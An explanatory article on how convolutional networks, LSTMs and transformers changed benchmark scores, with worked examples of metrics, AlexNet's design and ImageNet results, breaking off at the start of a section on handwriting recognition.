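# Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks: how each changed accuracy on image and text tasks, and whether the jumps were predictable

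## Architectures, benchmarks and scores

Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers are three designs, or *architectures*, of artificial neural network, a kind of computer program that learns a task from examples. An architecture specifies which units connect to which and what each unit computes. Researchers credit each architecture with a sudden gain in accuracy: convolutional networks in image recognition in 2012, recurrent networks in speech, handwriting and translation between about 2009 and 2016, and transformers in translation and text prediction from 2017.

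The 2012 jump in image recognition came from a convolutional network, now usually called AlexNet, which won that year's main competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes five convolutional layers, two ordinary layers after them and 60 million adjustable weights. The organisers' own history of the competition, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), also traces the turning point to large convolutional networks. Some accounts wrongly credit recurrent networks, which improved results on sequences such as speech and sentences. The confusion may come from handwriting, since a recurrent network can read it from an image of the page, but that task produces a string of letters rather than the name of an object in a photograph.

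### How a network learns, and what its architecture fixes

A network consists of many small units. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a unit receives three numbers (0.5, 0.6 and 0.1), multiplies them by its weights (0.2, 0.3 and 0.9) and adds the products to a constant, 0.5, to get 0.87. It then passes this sum through a fixed curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, giving an output of 0.70. The curve allows layers of units to compute functions that a single unit cannot, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Without it, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. In a network that classifies things, a last step turns the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

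Training sets the weights. They usually start at random values, and the first outputs are useless. For each training example the program compares the output with the right answer and computes the *loss*, a number that is larger the worse the output is. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one pass backwards through the layers. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* state the rule in one line:

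w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η (eta) is the step size. If a weight is 0.20, the slope is 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Training repeats this update many times for all the weights, across the training examples.

People choose a network's architecture before training starts, and gradient descent then changes only the weights. The architecture affects how many weights the network has to learn. If every unit in a layer of 10,000 units connects to every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image, the layer has 100 million weights. A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns, and a filter three pixels wide and three high uses the same nine weights at every position. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next. The most successful kind was the LSTM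 (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what the memory keeps. A *transformer* processes all positions of a training sequence in parallel and relies on *attention*, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In a fully connected layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example, and computing the gradients takes roughly four more operations per weight. A network with a million such weights therefore needs about six million operations per example, or six trillion for a million examples. A convolutional network does more arithmetic per weight because it applies each filter at every position. Making a network larger or training it for longer increases training compute and often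 improves the score, even if the architecture stays the same. A record score from a new architecture is therefore not enough to determine how much of the gain came from the architecture.

### The scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed test set and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In the ImageNet challenge, which AlexNet won, every team received the same set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The teams then ran their systems on test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld, and submitted the answers. Withholding the labels matters because a system can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones.

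The ImageNet score is *top-5 error*, the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that systems get five guesses because each test image has only one official label, though a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system cannot determine which of the two the label names. When they counted only the first guess, the competitors ranked in the same order. The better of their two trained human annotators had an error of 5.1% on 1,500 images. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without that training had a median error of 19%, but this figure is rough because they were staff and friends of the research group and had no time limit.

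Speech recognition uses *word error rate*. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the speaker said "she will send the signed letter to the office tomorrow", and the system wrote "she will send the sign letter to office tomorrow morning". The system replaced one word, dropped one and added one. The correct transcript has ten words, so the word error rate is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough extra words.

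Speech recognition error rates vary widely with the type of recording, so a claim about how much they have improved should name the test. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, list error rates for roughly the best systems of 2023–24: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

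Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. The usual measure is *BLEU*, which counts how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with one or more human ones. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the calculation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, a program finds the share of the machine's runs that also occur in a human translation. A repeated run counts only as many times as it occurs in a human translation, so "the the the the" gets one match, not four, if the human translation contains "the" once. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product) and multiplies it by a penalty if the machine translation is too short.

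Suppose the human translation is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and the machine's is "the committee will meet again Monday morning".

- All 7 single words match, as do 5 of the 6 pairs, 3 of the 5 triples and 2 of the 4 runs of four.
- The product 1 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71.
- The machine wrote 7 words against 8, which brings a penalty factor of e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.87.
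- BLEU is 0.71 × 0.87 = 0.61, which researchers usually write as 61.

The machine's sentence is good English and means the same thing, yet it loses 39 points for one missing "on". BLEU is meant to score a whole test set, where such quirks partly average out. Single sentences often score zero because no run of four words matches the reference. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with the ratings of 20 human judges on Chinese-to-English translations and found correlations of 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual ones. Those correlations come from three machine systems and two human translators. They support using BLEU to tell good systems from bad ones, but they are weaker evidence about a difference of a point or two between similar systems.

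In text prediction, a model guesses the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its *loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, the same as if the model had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time.

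Some older language models, which count how often words and short runs of words occur, show the range of perplexity. After training on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignored all context had a perplexity of 962 on fresh text from the same newspaper. A model that used the previous word reached 170, and one that used the previous two reached 109. The corresponding losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69. The second drop looks small next to the first when measured in perplexity, but less so when measured in loss, so the choice of scale affects what looks like a jump. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary and a test text.

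With the scores defined, the main episodes fit in a table.

| Task | Years | Architecture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 2012 | Convolutional network | Top-5 error: 16.4%, from 25.8% in 2011 |
| Handwriting and speech recognition | from about 2009 | Recurrent network, mostly LSTM | Word error rate |
| Translation | to 2016 | Recurrent network, mostly LSTM | BLEU |
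| Translation | from 2017 | Transformer | BLEU |
| Text prediction | from 2017 | Transformer | Loss or perplexity |

AlexNet's like-for-like error is 16.4%. Many accounts give 15.3%, which is the error of a version also trained on images from outside the competition set.

### What "paradigm shift" can mean

Calling these episodes paradigm shifts can mean that a score jumped, that progress sped up or that a field changed its methods. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the phrase in the 1960s, used it for something close to a change of method. In popular accounts of AI, it more often refers to a jump in a score.

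A jump is a year in which the best error on a benchmark falls much further than usual, before progress returns to its old pace. For example, the error might fall by two points a year, then by ten points in one year, then by two points a year again, so the field makes five years' worth of progress in one. If the yearly fall instead rises from two points to four and stays there, progress is faster but no single year stands out. Researchers may also all adopt a new method that scores no better than the old one, because it takes less compute to train or is easier to adapt.

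The two largest falls in error on ImageNet came the year before and the year after most entrants adopted convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues report best errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In 2012, the runner-up still used older methods and had an error of 26.2%. By 2013, the vast majority of entries were convolutional. The error almost halved in 2014, when the winner was a convolutional network with an improved design.

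Whether the rate of progress also rose is less clear, and depends on how the fall in error is measured. In percentage points, the error fell by 2.4 in 2011, 9.4 in 2012, 4.7 in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, so 2012 stands out. As a share of the previous year's error, the falls were 9%, 36%, 29% and 43%, so 2012 looks like the first of several fast years. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists later winning errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. These fit the second reading at least as far as 2015. But the competition began only in 2010, so any estimate of the earlier rate rests on a single year-on-year change, which is very little evidence.

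The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is also visible in how one textbook is organized. The 2019 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* covered recurrent networks in chapter 9. In the August 2026 edition, Jurafsky and Martin teach transformers in chapter 7, in a first volume about large language models, and recurrent networks in chapter 14, in a second volume of advanced topics. This is decent evidence of what the field now uses, but it doesn't show how much accuracy rose after the switch.

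Better scores do not always lead to wider use, either. *A History of Large Language Models* dates a neural network for predicting text to 2003, but most practical systems still relied on counts of short word sequences seven years later. The essay quotes Mnih and Teh, who wrote in 2012 that neural models performed better but were far less widely used because training took weeks, even on moderately sized collections of text.

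## Convolutional networks and the 2012 fall in image-recognition errors

### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network labels an image by passing its pixels through a series of layers, most of which apply small filters. The network moves each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the filter's weights by the pixel under it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the *feature map*, which has high values where the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

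In the example below, 1 is a bright pixel and 0 is a dark one. The image contains a bright vertical line, two pixels wide, that bends right in the bottom row.

```
image          filter      feature map     after ReLU    after pooling

0 0 1 1 0 0    -1 0 1      3  3 -3 -3      3 3 0 0       3 0
0 0 1 1 0 0    -1 0 1      2  3 -1 -3      2 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0    -1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1 0
```

The filter subtracts the left column of each patch from the right column, so it gives a high value where dark pixels lie to the left of bright ones. In the top left corner, each row of the patch is 0 0 1 and contributes 1, for a total of 3. Two steps to the right, where the bright pixels are on the left, each row is 1 1 0 and contributes −1, for a total of −3.

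Every value then goes through a fixed curve called a *nonlinearity*, without which extra layers would add nothing. AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A *pooling* step then keeps only the largest value in each block of four. The 24 pixels are now two numbers, which mean roughly "this kind of edge in the left half, none in the right half". A perfectly straight line would have given a slightly different feature map but the same two numbers, so pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in a pattern's position.

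A layer has many filters, each producing its own feature map. The filters in the next layer span many of these maps, so they can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. After several layers, each value depends on a large part of the image. The last layers are fully connected, and the final one gives a probability for each category. Gradient descent sets the filters along with all the other weights, so nobody has to design an edge filter. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the first layer of the trained AlexNet had filters for edges of various orientations and widths, and others for blobs of colour.

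A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. AlexNet's input is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels and three colours deep, which makes 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in all. The layer outputs 290,400 values, according to the 2017 reprint of the paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues. A fully connected layer with the same input and output would need 150,528 × 290,400 weights, or about 43.7 billion, which is 1.25 million times as many. Part of the reduction comes from connecting each output value to only 363 inputs instead of 150,528 (a factor of 415). The rest comes from reusing each filter at 55 × 55 positions (a factor of 3,025).

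Both savings rest on the assumptions that nearby pixels are the most closely related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues judged these assumptions mostly correct. They expected a convolutional network to be much easier to train than a fully connected network with layers of similar size, and its best possible accuracy to be only slightly worse.

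### Hand-designed features

Before 2012, most image-recognition systems learned only their last stage from labelled examples. People designed the earlier stages, which turned pixels into a fixed list of numbers called features. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* notes that training never changed these earlier stages. Progress therefore depended on people inventing better features.

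The University of Oxford's team called its 2012 entry a conventional pipeline in the abstracts that ImageNet published with the results. The entry worked in three steps.

1. The program took small patches from all over the image at several scales and described each one with numbers. One description was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions. The other summarized the patch's colours.
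2. It pooled the patches into one long list called a *Fisher vector*. The team had fitted 1,024 bell curves to the patch descriptions, in effect 1,024 typical patches. The Fisher vector records how the patches in a given image differ, on average, from each typical one. This took about 135,000 numbers.
3. A linear classifier for each of the 1,000 categories multiplied these numbers by its weights and added them up. The categories with the highest sums were the system's guesses.

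Only the linear classifiers learned from the labels. If SIFT discarded a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, training on more labelled photographs could not recover it.

By 2012, refinements to this approach brought only small gains. Oxford's plain version had an error of 27.3%, and a much more elaborate version that also used object detectors had an error of 27.0%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, combined classifiers based on several kinds of feature, and its four submissions had errors between 26.2% and 27.0%. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA reached 27.1%. All three groups used Fisher vectors, and their lowest errors were within a percentage point of one another and about ten points above AlexNet's.

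### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet entered the competition under the name SuperVision. The paper gives the size of each of the network's eight layers, so readers can calculate the number of weights and multiplications.

| Layer | Filters or units | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 | 224 million |
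| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 4 million |

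The convolutional layers hold about 4% of the weights but do about 92% of the multiplications. Krizhevsky and colleagues passed the 1.2 million training images through the network about 90 times. Training therefore took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting six operations per multiplication, including those for the gradients.

Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many identical calculations at once. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so the team put half of the filters on each. The two halves exchanged data only at certain layers. The second layer was not one of them, so each of its filters used only the 48 maps on its own GPU, out of the 96 that the first layer produced.

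ReLU made training faster. Older networks typically used an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so the correction that reaches the weights behind that unit shrinks to about a hundredth. The slope of ReLU is 1 for every positive input. In a test on small images, a four-layer convolutional network reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" ranks ReLU as the most important of the network's unusual features and says that experiments with such large networks would not have been possible without it.

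A network this large can also memorize its training images instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones, a problem called *overfitting*. Krizhevsky and colleagues reasoned that choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies about ten bits of information. The whole training set therefore supplies only about 12 million bits for setting 60 million weights. They used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

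*Data augmentation* creates altered copies of the training images. The team cut random 224-pixel squares out of images 256 pixels wide and mirrored half of them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although copies of the same photograph are very similar. They also shifted the colours at random, because a change in lighting does not change what an object is. *Dropout* sets the output of each unit to zero with a probability of one half at every training step. The team applied it to the first two fully connected layers, where most of the weights are. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units being active, so it has to learn something useful on its own. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

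The paper reports how much several of these choices improved the results. Top-1 error is the share of images for which a system's first guess is wrong.

| Choice | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Averaging guesses over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
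| Scaling down outputs when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling blocks | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts | over 1 | not given |
| Keeping any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |

No single choice in the table comes close to explaining the gap of almost ten points to the runner-up. The five top-5 figures add up to 5.8 points, so if the effects were additive, a network without any of these refinements would have had an error of about 22%, four points lower than the best Fisher-vector entry. This is a rough estimate because the team changed one thing at a time and the effects may overlap. The figure for the two GPUs is also probably too low, since the one-GPU network had as many filters in its last convolutional layer as the two-GPU network.

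Dropout and the cropped and mirrored copies of the images probably mattered most, but the paper gives no figures for their effects and reports only "substantial overfitting" without them. Together they made it possible to train a network of this size on 1.2 million images, so their contribution is hard to separate from that of size. Depth clearly mattered, since removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about two points, even though no convolutional layer holds more than 1.5% of the weights.

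### The competition results

The table lists the top-5 errors of the winning entries. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only systems trained on the supplied images. The 2015 and 2017 figures come from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | SIFT and texture features, linear classifier (NEC and University of Illinois) | 28.2% |
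| 2011 | Fisher vectors, linear classifier (Xerox) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Five convolutional networks, averaged (AlexNet, Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Several large convolutional networks, averaged (Clarifai) | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Deeper and wider convolutional network (GoogLeNet, Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Convolutional networks with residual connections (ResNet, Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Convolutional networks | 2.25% |

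AlexNet's two published error rates come from two submissions. One averaged the predictions of five networks of the kind described above and had an error of 16.4%, compared with 18.2% for a single network. For the other, the team trained two more networks on the whole ImageNet collection as it stood in autumn 2011, which had 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, then adjusted them to the competition's 1,000 categories. Averaging these two with the original five gave an error of 15.3%. The abstract of the AlexNet paper compares this 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, which makes the lead look about a percentage point larger than it was with equal training data.

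Chance cannot explain AlexNet's lead over the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the 100,000 test images and calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's. AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results.

Comparisons between 2011 and 2012 are less exact, because the organisers changed the categories. They replaced 321 in 2011, and in 2012 they swapped 90 for breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. Xerox's results suggest that the 2012 test was harder. Its team won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012, with partners from INRIA, its error rate was 27.1%, even though improved training had lowered its error on practice images by about two points. If the 2012 test was harder, the official error rates understate that year's fall.

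The comparison is cleaner on the 2010 test images, where that year's winner had an error of 28.2%, the best system published since then had 25.7%, and a single AlexNet had 17.0%. AlexNet's improvement of 8.7 points from the best earlier system is close to the official 9.4, so the new categories did not cause the jump. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 images, whose labels were public by then, so they may have tuned their network slightly to that test. This is a small concern because the 2012 result was similar and its test labels were hidden.

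The older approach was also still improving. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an entry from the National University of Singapore, described as a "traditional framework", with an error of 22.4%. The test images were the same as in 2012, so this was almost four points better than the 2012 runner-up. The best convolutional entry improved by 4.7 points over the same year. The two approaches were thus improving at fairly similar rates, about ten points apart, and the large fall in 2012 came from the field switching from one to the other.

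The winner led the next team by 5.4 points in 2010, 5.2 in 2011 and 9.8 in 2012, then by 1.2 in 2013 and 0.7 in 2014. The 2012 lead was less than twice as large as either of the earlier ones. The lead shrank quickly after 2012 because Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their GPU code and a full description of the network, so other teams could copy the method.

Later gains came largely from deeper networks. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and Oxford's 2014 entry, which came second with an error of 7.3%, had up to 19. GoogLeNet added layers that reduce the number of feature maps before the filters that need the most computation, so it could be deeper and wider without needing much more. Simply stacking more layers eventually stopped helping, however. Very deep networks had higher errors than shallower ones even on their training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Gradient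 descent was failing to find good weights, which had to exist because the extra layers could in principle pass their input on unchanged.

In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research solved this problem with *residual connections*. A connection of this kind carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers in the block compute. If the block receives 2.0 and the ideal output is 2.1, its layers only have to learn the difference, 0.1. If the ideal output equals the input, they only have to push their weights towards zero, which is much easier than learning to copy the input through several layers of filters and nonlinearities. The addition also gives the gradients a direct path back to the early layers. With these connections the team could train networks of 152 layers. The winning error almost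 halved that year, though some of the gain came from averaging several networks in the winning entry.

### Precursors

AlexNet's main parts, filters and pooling followed by fully connected layers, were already in the convolutional networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. According to Dive into Deep Learning, their design, later known as LeNet, already learned every stage from raw pixels. A digit reader needs to distinguish only ten categories in small, tidy images. For photographs, convolutional networks still took too much computation to train at a large scale, and labelled collections were mostly limited to tens of thousands of images. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the leading image-recognition contest before ImageNet, had about 20,000 images in 20 categories, while ImageNet's competition had almost 1.5 million in 1,000.

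Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already published a GPU-trained convolutional network for object recognition by early 2011, and their networks won several smaller contests that year, including one for recognizing traffic signs. By early 2012 they had brought the error on a standard set of handwritten digits below 0.3%, close to human performance. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite this work and compare their two-GPU layout with Cireşan's design. They also took ReLU from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, and the practice of training on altered copies of images from work going back at least to 2003. The newest part was dropout, which Hinton's group had described only a few months before the competition.

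ImageNet errors therefore fell more abruptly than the underlying methods improved. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates the 2012 fall to three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on how one measures error. But no team entered a large convolutional network in 2010 or 2011, so the contest's scores in those years did not reflect what such networks could do. If Cireşan's group or another had entered a GPU-trained network in 2011, the fall might well have been spread over two years. This is a guess, since the group's networks were built for smaller images and fewer categories, and dropout did not exist yet. Still, the smaller contests in 2011 gave better grounds for expecting the 2012 result than ImageNet's first two years did.

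In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years. They call ImageNet, a labelled collection large enough to show what such networks could do, "the essential missing ingredient". They also say that deep networks had needed far more computation than was available in the 1980s. On their account, the architecture had long been ready, but there was not enough data and computing power to use it on photographs until around 2012.

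### Limits of the score

Once errors were low, mistakes in the labels began to matter. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or about 0.3%, though five is too few for a precise rate. That hardly affects AlexNet's 16.4% error, but it would be about a seventh of the 2.25% error in 2017. Ambiguous photographs are a larger problem. The same team sorted the roughly 100 mistakes that GoogLeNet made on these images and attributed 24 to photographs with several listed objects and no clear main one. Even five guesses may miss the labelled object in such photographs, so a better score partly reflects better guesses about which object was likely to be labelled.

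Comparisons with people are less conclusive than they seem. The 2015 error rate of 3.57% is lower than the better human annotator's 5.1%, but the human figure comes from one person who had practised on 500 images. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample, and about half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000. More than a third of the better annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 dog breeds. The comparison therefore tests people's knowledge of breeds and of the category list as well as their ability to recognize objects.

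Accuracy also varied widely between categories. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved in each category. These accuracies averaged 94.6% and reached 100% in 121 categories, but the lowest was 59.0%. The hardest categories included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. Accuracy was higher for animals and other natural things (97.0%) than for manufactured ones (92.8%).

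GoogLeNet's mistakes also included 22 on small or thin objects, 13 on photographs with colour or contrast filters, and six on drawings, statues, toys and other depictions. The human annotator made only one mistake on filtered photographs and none on small objects or depictions. Most test images were ordinary photographs from the same kinds of websites as the training images, so a low error on them is weak evidence about accuracy on images from other sources, where filters or drawings may be more common.

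Locating an object was harder than naming it. The 2012 competition's second task required a system to name an object and draw a box around it. AlexNet won this task too, but its error was 34.2%, about twice its error on naming alone. Between 2012 and 2014, the best error fell by about 60% on naming but by only about a quarter on the combined task.

The low error also did not carry over to a longer list of categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with one more convolutional layer on 10,184 ImageNet categories and measured a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best earlier system. This lead over older methods was larger than the one on the competition's 1,000 categories.

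## Recurrent networks in speech, handwriting, translation and images

A recurrent network carries a memory from one step of a sequence to the next. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can process sequences of any length. A step may be a word, a point on the path of a pen or a hundredth of a second of sound.

In the simplest version the memory is a list of numbers, h, which the network replaces at every step:

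h_t = tanh(W·x_t + U·h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t−1} is the memory from the step before, W and U are weights, and b is a list of constants. Another layer turns h_t into an output. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with W = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the memory is tanh(1) = 0.76 after the first step, tanh(0.5 × 0.76) = 0.36 after the second and 0.18 after the third. The first input's effect on the memory roughly halves at each step.

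### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation treats a recurrent network as a very deep network, with one layer for each step and the same weights in every layer. The gradient that links an error to an input 100 steps earlier contains a product of 100 factors, one for each step. In a network with one unit, each factor is the recurrent weight U times the slope of tanh at that step. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.000027, so the early input has practically no influence on training. If every factor is 0.99, the product is about 0.37. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem, a very large gradient, since 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,800.

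*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extends this to networks with many units. If the recurrent weights can stretch the memory by a factor of at most λ, and the slope of the curve is at most γ, then the gradient across k steps shrinks at least as fast as (λγ)^k whenever λγ is below 1. The maximum slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic curve, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In a network with logistic units, gradients therefore vanish whenever λ is below 4.

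Exploding gradients have a simple remedy, which Pascanu and colleagues call clipping. If the gradient is longer than some limit, the program scales it down to that limit. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix. *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018) points out that the contributions from distant inputs disappear while those from recent inputs stay large. Larger training steps don't solve this because they magnify both. The network therefore learns short-range patterns and misses long-range ones. Graves, Liwicki and colleagues put the practical limit at gaps of about ten steps, or a tenth of a second of speech, in *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* (2009).

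### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the LSTM in 1997 to solve this problem. It adds a second memory, the *cell* c, and three gates that control it:

```
f   = σ(W_f·x_t + U_f·h_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
i   = σ(W_i·x_t + U_i·h_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
o   = σ(W_o·x_t + U_o·h_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
z   = tanh(W_z·x_t + U_z·h_{t−1} + b_z)    new content
c_t = f × c_{t−1} + i × z                  cell
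h_t = o × tanh(c_t)                        output
```

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, so every gate has a value between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The forget gate sets how much of the cell's old value to keep, the input gate how much new content to add, and the output gate how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. Some versions also feed the cell's value into the gates.

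Suppose a cell holds 2.0 and the new content is 0.5. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an input gate of 0.01, the cell's value becomes 0.99 × 2.0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.985, almost unchanged. With a forget gate of 0 and an input gate of 1, the new content replaces the old value and the cell holds 0.5.

The old cell state reaches the new one without passing through a weight matrix or a tanh, so going back one step along this path multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate, f. A forget gate of 1 preserves the whole gradient over any distance. Over 100 steps, a forget gate of 0.99 preserves 37% of the gradient, and one of 0.9 preserves almost none. Gradients can therefore still vanish in an LSTM, but training can push the forget gate towards 1 in cells where a long memory lowers the loss.

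The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, so its cells kept everything. Later researchers added the gate to let the network reset a cell. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing in one respect, on speech, handwriting and music. In 5,400 training runs, which used about 15 years of processor time, no variant was significantly better than the standard design. The forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell's output were the design's most critical parts.

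If the whole sequence is available in advance, two LSTMs can process it in opposite directions and feed the same output layer. This *bidirectional* arrangement helps with handwriting, where a badly formed letter may be identifiable only from the letters on both sides of it.

### Training on unsegmented input

A speech recording usually comes with a transcript, but not with labels showing when each sound occurs. Joined-up handwriting has a similar problem, because a program needs to know where each letter begins and ends to recognize it, but can't find those boundaries without recognizing the letters. Older ways of training recurrent networks needed a label for every step, so someone had to divide up the input first.

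*Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), which dates from 2006, removes this requirement. At each step the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank (written here as `_`), which means "no letter here". A path is a sequence with one symbol per step. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so both `aa_t` and `a_tt` become "at". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so `o_o` gives "oo" but `ooo` gives "o".

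Suppose the correct transcript is "at" and the network gives these probabilities over three steps:

| Symbol | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Five of the 27 possible paths become "at". The probability of a path is the product of its three entries:

- `aat`: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224
- `att`: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168
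- `a_t`: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168
- `_at`: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064
- `at_`: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021

The path probabilities add up to 0.645, so the loss is −ln 0.645 = 0.44. Gradient descent raises this total, so nobody has to decide which path is correct.

With 81 symbols and 300 steps there are 81³⁰⁰ paths, far too many to list. The program instead records, for each step and each position in the transcript, the total probability of all partial paths that reach that position at that step. It calculates each total from a few totals at the previous step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps times the length of the transcript.

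CTC requires the output to follow the same order as the input, which is true of speech and handwriting but not of translation. Its prediction at each step depends on the input but not on the letters already output, so a good system usually adds a dictionary or a language model.

### Handwriting

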